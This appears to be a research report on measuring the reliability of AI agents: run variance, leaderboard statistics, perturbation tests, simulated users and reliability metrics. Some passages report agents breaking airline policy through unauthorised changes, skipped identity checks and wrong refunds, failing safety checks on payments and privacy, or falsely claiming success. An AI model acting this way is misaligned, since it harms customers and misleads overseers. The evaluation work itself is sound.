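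The transcripts often contained an earlier warning. In 96% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs, a tool had returned an error or a search had found nothing, and the agent never recovered. In a run by one of the tested models, an employee with read-only access to a system asked for write access. The agent tried to grant it as new access and got an error because the employee already had an account. Tool errors didn't necessarily cause all the failures in the 96%, since the researchers gave the label for unrecovered errors priority when a run had several problems.

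The models differed greatly in how their results varied between runs:

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some runs | Passed no runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

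GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have average scores about a point apart, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks as Kimi when a pass required success on all 20 runs. Kimi solved 476 tasks at least once, compared with Astra's 360. Kimi's higher count is useful only if someone can tell which of the 20 attempts was correct and the wrong attempts haven't already changed real records.

The counts are a better guide than the paper's pass^20 figures, most of which are estimated by raising the success rate to a power. For GPT-5.4, this method gives 30.6%, but the count is 128 of 507 tasks, or 25.2%.

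Some of the inconsistency may come from the test itself. Li and colleagues counted technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. If 1% of runs failed this way, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only about 82% of tasks. They also used a medium reasoning setting and capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, so the same models might do better with a higher setting or a higher cap.

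### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, repeating the whole benchmark ten times for each combination. The best and worst scores among the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

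The scores varied about as much with the temperature set to zero, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can depend on which other requests the machine is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks.

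One changed word can then change what the agent does next. In two zero-temperature runs on a task from the web framework Django, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. In one run, it then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory and succeeded. A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

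Differences between runs can grow larger on long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), repeated runs of one model on a single office task scored from 0 to 0.679, even though the software started in the same state each time. Benchmarks that use the live web, such as GAIA, can't guarantee the same starting state, since a page may change or go offline between runs.

Simulated users also add variation. In ThinkingBox the opening request is fixed, but the later replies differ from run to run and are sometimes wrong. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of these replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Li and colleagues had people check a sample, and these reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. An agent can fail through no fault of its own if the simulated user gives it a false detail.

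An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only how strictly it enforced those amounts as limits. Going from the strictest setting to no limits raised the score by 6 points and cut crashes and similar technical failures from 5.8% of runs to 0.5%.

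Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. The score hardly changed as resources rose to three times the recommended amount, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents could use methods that were impossible with fewer resources. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this.

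Repeating a test averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct for a machine that is too small, since that affects every run. Technical problems can also change which tasks count. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini.

### How much a gap on a leaderboard means

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that someone might give an agent. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For $T$ tasks with one run each and a success rate of $p$, it is

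$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

An agent that scores 90% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 84% to 96%. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points.

Running each task ten times produces 1,000 results, but they are not worth 1,000 tasks. Ten runs of one very hard task mostly tell us again that the task is hard. The statistic that captures this is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for Agent A, whose repeats add nothing, and 0 for Agent B, whose repeats are as good as new tasks. With $n$ runs per task, the standard error becomes

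$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

In *Unsatz*, the correlation was 0.45 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1. The table uses 0.5.

| Test | Standard error at 90% | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 0.9 | 1.6 |

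In ThinkingBox, treating Claude Opus 5's 10,140 runs as independent would understate the standard error. It would give about 0.5 points, whereas Li and colleagues calculate 1.9 points because the runs cover only 507 tasks.

Repeats are more valuable for narrower questions, such as whether a change to an agent improves its score on a fixed set of tasks. With typical variation on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that each version needs about nine full runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement. Even then, the version that scores higher might not do so on a different 500 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the 2.2-to-6.0-point spread isn't universal, so evaluators need to measure the variation in their own setup.

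A comparison of two agents can be more precise when both attempt the same tasks, because only the tasks that one passes and the other fails favour either agent. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 50 tasks that Claude Opus failed, and Claude Opus passed 45 that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 68% of the time.

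By the same reasoning, on a 100-task benchmark with one run per task, an agent needs a lead of at least six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. A three-point lead is clearest when the agents' results differ on only three tasks and the leader passes all three. Even then, one of two equally good agents would pass all three a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

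Many leaderboards have gaps far smaller than this. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, and its top two systems scored 34.4% and 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task. A gap of two or three points also means little if the agents ran on different machines or if a developer published the best of several runs. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below three points unless the setups match. With a typical spread of 1.5 points between runs, the best of ten will be about 2.3 points above the average by luck alone.

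Small gaps matter on a large benchmark when scores are near 100%. A score of 99.4% on 642 tasks has a standard error of only 0.3 points, so a two-point lead at that level would probably be real.

Agents that tie on one benchmark may not be equally good. Vrdoljak and colleagues point to the DeepSWE leaderboard, where Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all scored between 71.4% and 72.3%. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so one task separates first place from fourth. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, and the researchers selected its tasks to be difficult for leading models. On that benchmark, Opus scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, still too close to separate, while Gemini scored 40.0% and DeepSeek scored between 32% and 34%.

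## Changing the wording, the tools and the working conditions

Running the same task again shows how much an agent's results vary under identical conditions, but in real use conditions usually change. One customer types a single sentence and another sends three paragraphs, or a tool that worked yesterday times out today. Researchers measure the effect of such differences with perturbation experiments. They keep a task and its correct answer fixed, change one condition, and compare the agent's success rate with its rate on the original version.

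### What makes a change fair

Suppose an agent has to book a flight for 15 January. An experimenter could replace the date with "tomorrow" and set the agent's clock to 14 January. The correct booking is still the same, so if the agent fails more often, it is sensitive to the wording. If the experimenter instead removes the date, the agent has to ask or guess, so a lower success rate mainly shows that the task has become harder.

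*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) counts two requests as the same task if they should lead to the same final state of the environment, whatever steps the agent takes. The same program can then grade both versions. But the program can't tell whether the two requests mean the same thing, so people need to read at least a sample of them.

The experimenter then compares each task with its own altered version. If $s_t$ is the agent's success rate on the original version of task $t$ and $s'_t$ is its rate on the altered one, the average effect over $T$ tasks is

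$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s'_t - s_t)$$

Every task is run both with and without the change, so large differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the comparison. Each version of a task still needs several runs, or ordinary variation between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the change.

### Rewording a request and leaving things out

Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The lighter changes to the wording were synonyms, reordered requirements and different date formats. The heavier ones added paraphrasing, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The study included 1,280 task runs, with 480 for each model in the main experiment. In those runs, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier changes.

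Those percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, so the whole drop comes from 14 runs on 20 tasks. Half the runs at each level, including the baseline, also had deliberate tool failures. Because the heavier level combines several changes, the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop. Both models were already old when the study came out, so the study is now more useful for its design than for its figures.

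In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that separates wording from missing information. They first compared the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. They found that 88% of the real requests contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. The real requests were also mostly casual, while the benchmark issues were mostly formal.

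Kim and colleagues then made several versions of 381 benchmark tasks. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each issue into categories, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps that reproduce the bug. It then rewrote them in a casual style but left code and error messages alone. The underlying task and its reference solution stayed the same. Two people checked 100 samples from each stage. A second model, which agreed with them at least 97% of the time, checked all 403 candidate tasks, and the researchers dropped 22.

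All seven models in the study did worse on requests as sparse as the real ones, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The success rate of the strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. To find the cause, Kim and colleagues gave four of the models bug reports with less and less information. The table shows the four models' average success rate on 192 bug fixes.

| Version of the bug report | Average success |
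|---|---|
| Original issue | 56.2% |
| Casual wording, nothing left out | 56.2% |
| Miscellaneous details also removed | 54.5% |
| Description of the computing environment also removed | 55.2% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug also removed | 54.4% |
| Desired behaviour also removed | 46.4% |

Casual wording made no difference on average, and no single model's score changed by more than 1.6 points. The models therefore did well on the part of the experiment that tests robustness, and they showed little sign of relying on having memorised the original text. Almost all of the loss came from leaving out the desired behaviour.

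That loss occurs mostly because the task is harder. If a user reports only that a program crashes on empty input, the agent could make the program return an empty result or show a clear error message. Either fix might be reasonable, but the hidden tests may accept only the one that the original developers chose. A very capable agent may find clues to their choice in the surrounding code. In real use it could also ask the user, but SWE-bench doesn't allow that.

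The effect was smaller for new features. Leaving out the reason for wanting the feature lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was clear for only one of the four models. Kim and colleagues didn't test the leading models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a user wants from a short request.

Users also give bad advice. Reports in SWE-bench often include a guess at the cause of a bug, such as a particular variable being empty. An experiment in *XYEval* (2026) replaces this guess with a misleading suggestion but keeps the facts of the bug. The agent still gets the error messages and the expected behaviour, so if it follows the advice and fails, the cause isn't a lack of information.

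### Tools that change or fail

Software companies often rename tools and change their formats. Suppose a travel company renames the tool "hold_flight" to "reserve_flight". This is a fair test of an agent if its list of tools has the new name and an accurate description, but not if its instructions still tell it to use "hold_flight". Likewise, an agent should cope when the field "price" in a tool's results becomes "total_price", but it can't be expected to if the new field leaves out the currency and the agent has no other way to find it.

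Gupta calls such format changes "schema drift" and lists them among the faults that an agent can't fix by retrying. When the study compares individual faults, it includes only timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) and incomplete responses, so it has no separate figure for schema drift.

A failed call is easier to study. In Gupta's setup, an agent trying to confirm a booking might get a timeout error, then call the tool again and may succeed. With failures in roughly 15% to 20% of calls, an agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools recovered from 38 of 47 faults. A more elaborate design, which also had the agent reflect on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The simpler design's higher recovery rate could easily be due to chance.

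These timeouts are also easier to handle than many real ones. Gupta's software returns the error without carrying out the action, so trying again is safe. In a real booking system, the booking may go through before the connection fails, and a second call could then buy a second ticket. A good test of this case would require the agent to check for an existing booking before retrying, and would count duplicates as failures.

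Some faults make the original goal impossible. If a service suspends the account an agent needs to make a booking, retrying won't help, and the best response is to stop and report the problem. A grader that checks only for the booking would give this agent a zero, the same score as an agent that falsely claimed success.

### People in place of simulated users

In τ-bench and ThinkingBox, a language model plays the customer. Replacing it with a person changes the working conditions but not the agent, the task or the grader. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

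The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers tended to be polite and to give all their details at once. Polite language appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% of its messages were very short, compared with 29% of people's. A person might begin by asking for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer gives a full name, an email address and an order number straight away.

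Prompting a simulated user to act more like a person may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues tried such a prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. It brought some habits closer to people's, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates matched the human results less closely.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

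They then had people attempt 18 of these tasks. They picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that always failed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks that always succeeded. The average with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which seems close, but the results on particular tasks were much further apart:

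| Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

Part of the rise in the first row is probably luck, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth attempt. The fall in the second row is harder to explain by luck, though each row covers only three tasks.

The agent also succeeded more often with some groups of users than with others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among younger participants, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

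Agents' lower success with people can be partly due to the users' own mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged that the user was the main cause of 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. For example, a participant might forget to request the second of two refunds. The agent can't know about that refund, but τ-bench still scores the run 0 because the final database is wrong. Some of these failures come from the experiment itself, since real customers don't have a script to follow.

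Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the automatic grader had marked as failures. The 63.6% figure is therefore best read as a comparison with simulated users under that grader, not as the share of people who got what they wanted.

Simulated users could overstate every agent's success and still rank the agents correctly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) also distinguishes a simulator's likeness to people from its usefulness for evaluating agents. Neither of the two studies can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent.

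### Everyday tasks in cluttered workspaces

Most benchmarks give an agent the files it needs and few others, but personal computers are full of old drafts, duplicate records and outdated saved pages. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday tasks modelled on the most common kinds of request in a set of over 10 million real requests to AI assistants. In the 90 tasks that have a checklist, the median request is 43 words long and the median workspace contains 188 files. An agent passes one of these tasks only if GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge, finds that it has met every item on the checklist. Programs grade the other ten tasks.

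In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and write a short note listing the files it used to decide. It has to consider the group's budget, travel times and dietary needs. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but a later email confirms that it is closed that evening for a private event. Another restaurant has two branches, and the available reservation is at the more distant one.

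The agent picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, so the old web page rarely misled it. Only 220 runs passed, though, and 518 failed solely because the note didn't name the required files. The user had asked for those files, so the agent did fail to follow the whole request in those 518 runs, but it wasn't misled by outdated information.

ShellBench can't measure how much clutter lowers an agent's success. A perturbation experiment would run the dinner request twice, with and without the old page in the workspace. ShellBench has only the cluttered version, so its scores combine the effect of the clutter with the difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the checklists.

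*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported the first results in November, covering 12 models in five harnesses over 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the best average at 62.5%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. The December version covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, and GPT-6 Astra still has the highest average. These averages combine three settings for how long a model reasons. At the highest setting, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 66.4%, but it scores only 50.5% at the lowest.

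Agents did not succeed consistently. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%. Across all models and harnesses in the December version, agents passed all three attempts in 26.5% of cases. The judge may account for some of this inconsistency, because it graded each run only once. When people checked a sample of its decisions on single checklist items, they confirmed 186 of 198 passes and 64 of 80 fails. One wrong decision can change the result of a whole task, and Koc and colleagues did not compare the judge's whole-task grades with human grades.

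*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of runs in November failed at least one safety check. With the added models, the figure is 17.1%. Of the runs that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% still failed a safety check.

The checks vary in seriousness. Some concern duplicate payments or the release of private information. The most frequently failed check among the published tasks required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. The judge's safety decisions are also uncertain. Human reviewers agreed with only 10 of its 17 safety fails, but they found mistakes in 3 of 84 passes. Because passes are much more common than fails, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than 17.1%.

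### Changing the harness

ShellBench provides a controlled comparison of harnesses, because the same model attempts the same tasks in each one. Averaged over the 18 models that ran in all five, the harnesses scored between 42.2% and 44.7%, but the differences were larger for particular models. The table shows the five models with the highest averages.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
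|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

For these five models, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness is 9.6 points, larger than the 7.9-point median gap between the best and worst model in a given harness. Chance alone would produce a gap of perhaps two or three points, judging by how much scores varied between repeated attempts. Much of the rest comes from Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, which suits Anthropic's Fable 5.2 but not the other four models. Without Claude Code, the median gap is 3.8 points, close to the few points that other researchers found for strong models on programming tasks.

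Gemini's low scores in two harnesses may be partly due to technical problems. In Pi and Claude Code, about 13% of its runs failed every item on the checklist, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that the agent delivered no files. In the other three harnesses, at most 1.3% of its runs did. Switching harnesses changes the instructions, the tools and the software environment all at once, so the cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

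A harness can matter much more when a task depends on remembering earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. It scored 99.9%, and cost less to run, in a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests.

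## Twelve measures of reliability applied to fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested consistency, robustness, predictability and safety on the same 15 models, using twelve measures. The experiments described so far each tested one or two properties, mostly on different tasks and models. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy (the average success rate) brought only small gains in reliability. They chose the measures before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice. The final version of the paper, from June 2026, adds newer models and corrects a formula in the earlier preprint.

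### The experiment

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They used one harness for each benchmark, with a limit of ten minutes per GAIA question and five minutes per airline task.

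The plan was to run every task five times under identical conditions, then repeat the tasks with one condition changed:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One example is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Faults.** The software made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and rate limits.
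- **Formats.** The names and formats in the tools changed. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the transcripts to check for broken rules and judge how serious any errors were.

### How the measures work

For outcome consistency, let $p$ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a given task. The score for that task is

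$$(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Five runs can't split evenly, so no task can score 0.

This matters for reading the results. Suppose an agent's success on every task is a coin flip. All five runs agree with probability 2/32, they split four to one with probability 10/32, and they split three to two with probability 20/32. The average score is therefore

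$$\frac{2}{32}(1)+\frac{10}{32}(0.36)+\frac{20}{32}(0.04)=0.2$$

With $K$ runs, a coin-flip agent scores $1/K$ on average. A measured score of $C$ corresponds to about $(KC-1)/(K-1)$ with unlimited runs, so 0.60 from five runs corresponds to about 0.50. The preprint's formula had a different problem, because it gave 0 to any task without a unanimous result and so scored a four-to-one split the same as a three-to-two split.

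The other three consistency measures compare how the agent works across runs. One compares how often it uses each type of action, and another compares the order of its actions. The third measures how much its use of resources, such as time and tool calls, varies. If resource use typically varies by 20% of its average, the score on this third measure is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82.

All three robustness measures are ratios, one each for faults, changed formats and paraphrases:

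$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the change}}{\text{original accuracy}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that succeeds on 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.75. Scores are capped at 1, so good luck can't offset bad luck for an agent that the changes don't affect at all, and it will score slightly below 1 on average.

There are also three measures of predictability. For calibration, the researchers sort runs into bins by stated confidence. In each bin $b$, containing $n_b$ of the $N$ runs, they compare the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with the actual success rate $\bar{y}_b$:

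$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left\lvert \bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right\rvert$$

Discrimination, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed run. Pure guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines both properties by averaging the squared gap between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

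$$P_{\text{Brier}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

These measures can disagree, as they do for the two imaginary agents with 90% success. Agent A's confidence was 95% when it succeeded and 20% when it failed, while agent B's was always 90%.

| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The two safety measures are the share of runs without a violation and the average severity of the violations that occur. Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the harm score is 1 minus the average. Together they give

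$$R_{\text{safety}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation})$$

### Working through GPT-5.5

Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* gives the model's accuracy on the 26 airline tasks as 79.5%. That fits three runs per task, with 62 successes in 78 runs, but not five, because no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The published figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku on these tasks also fit three runs. With three runs per task, a coin-flip agent would average 0.33 on outcome consistency, rather than the 0.2 it would average with five.

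GPT-5.5's outcome consistency is 0.829. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores $(2/3-1)^2$, or 1/9, so the figure means that 21 tasks had the same result every time and five did not:

$$\frac{21+5\times\frac{1}{9}}{26}=0.829$$

With unlimited runs the score would be about 0.74. The remaining scores combine as follows.

| Aspect | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average of outcomes (0.829), actions (0.849) and resources (0.840) | 0.839 |
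| Predictability | Brier score: 1 − 0.156 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | Average of faults (1.000), formats (0.919) and paraphrases (1.000) | 0.973 |
| Overall reliability | Average of the three scores above | 0.885 |
| Safety, kept separate | 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 | 0.962 |

The score for actions is itself an average of 0.883 for the types of action and 0.815 for their order.

Some of these scores look better than they are. If GPT-5.5 had reported the same 79.5% confidence after every run, its Brier score would have been 0.837. Its actual confidence ratings improved on that by only 0.007. The robustness score for formats reflects a drop in accuracy from 79.5% to about 73%, but this could easily be chance, because with so few tasks the standard error of the original accuracy alone is about 7 points.

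The safety score is based on 78 runs, five of which had violations. Their average severity was 0.6, so at least one must have been rated high.

### Consistency and robustness

The same measures are available for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about four months before GPT-5.5. The airline figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page and the GPT-5.5 page, and the GAIA figures come from the university's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

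| Measure | GPT-5.2, airline | GPT-5.5, airline | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrases | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
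| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency barely changed. Across all 15 models, outcome consistency on GAIA ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. Claude 3 Haiku answers only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, yet its consistency score of 0.84 ties with three of the most accurate models. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

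Agents are also more consistent from run to run in the types of action they choose than in the order in which they take them. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in planning. But part of the gap comes from the measures themselves, since any change in the types of action also changes the sequence. An agent that reaches the right answer in different ways may also be harder to audit but no less useful.

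Faults made little difference to most models. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for faults. However, the test is much milder than a failure probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published code, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees any error, and these retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that return an error to the agent is therefore

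$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021$$

An agent that makes ten calls has only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one error, and it can retry if it does. The near-perfect scores mostly show that agents cope with rare, temporary faults. Gupta's experiment was a harder test because the agents had to handle recovery themselves.

Paraphrases separated the models more clearly, especially on GAIA, where scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scores 0.77 for paraphrases, which means its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. The drops on τ-bench were generally smaller. The researchers say this is because a customer-service agent has only a few valid sequences of tool calls to choose from, while an agent on the open web that misreads a task can end up running an entirely different search.

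Some of these drops may come from paraphrases that changed the task. The researchers removed very short paraphrases but report no human check that the others kept their meaning. One published example turns "3 checked bags" into three bags that the traveller will have "with me", which could mean cabin bags, though it comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results. A paraphrase can also make a task easier. One version of the Eiffel Tower question names France and Paris, which the agent originally had to work out.

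Kim and colleagues found that casual wording alone made no difference on average in programming requests, and they had people check samples of the rewritten requests. Both results may be right, since the tasks and models differ, but the Princeton result is weaker evidence that wording alone causes failures.

### Confidence and violations

Calibration has improved considerably in newer models, particularly Anthropic's, but discrimination has not improved consistently across the two benchmarks. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on the airline tasks but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA. The most accurate agent in Princeton University's tracker succeeds 80.0% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.54, barely better than guessing.

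An agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting better at judging its own work. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence after every task, whether it succeeds or fails. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.65 to 0.85 because its accuracy is now closer to 95%. Rising accuracy probably accounts for some of the recent gains in calibration, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. But on GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

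Rule violations have become much rarer. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, got amounts wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of the policy. Princeton University's results imply that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, broke a rule in 50 of 78 runs, compared with four for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

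The violations that remain are not clearly milder. Their average severity was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.625 for GPT-5.2 and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, all above the weight for a medium violation. The averages are very uncertain because each newer model had only four or five violations.

All of these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and the researchers list human validation as future work. GPT-4o is a 2024 model that often failed τ-bench tasks itself, so it may overlook mistakes by agents that are much better at the job. It could also misread the policy and flag a correct refund.

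### What changes when the faulty tasks go

An earlier version of the tracker, which used the old consistency formula, included 13 agents and reported results with and without the 24 faulty airline tasks. The averages below come from two Princeton University *Benchmark* pages, one for all 50 tasks and one for the 26 left after removing the faulty ones.

| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks without known errors |
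|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Share of tasks with the same result in every run | 52% | 52% |

If an agent handles a request correctly and says it is confident, but the answer key is wrong, the test records both a failure and overconfidence. Removing the task corrects both errors, so accuracy and calibration improve together. Consistency doesn't improve, because a faulty task can produce repeated failures as easily as mixed results.

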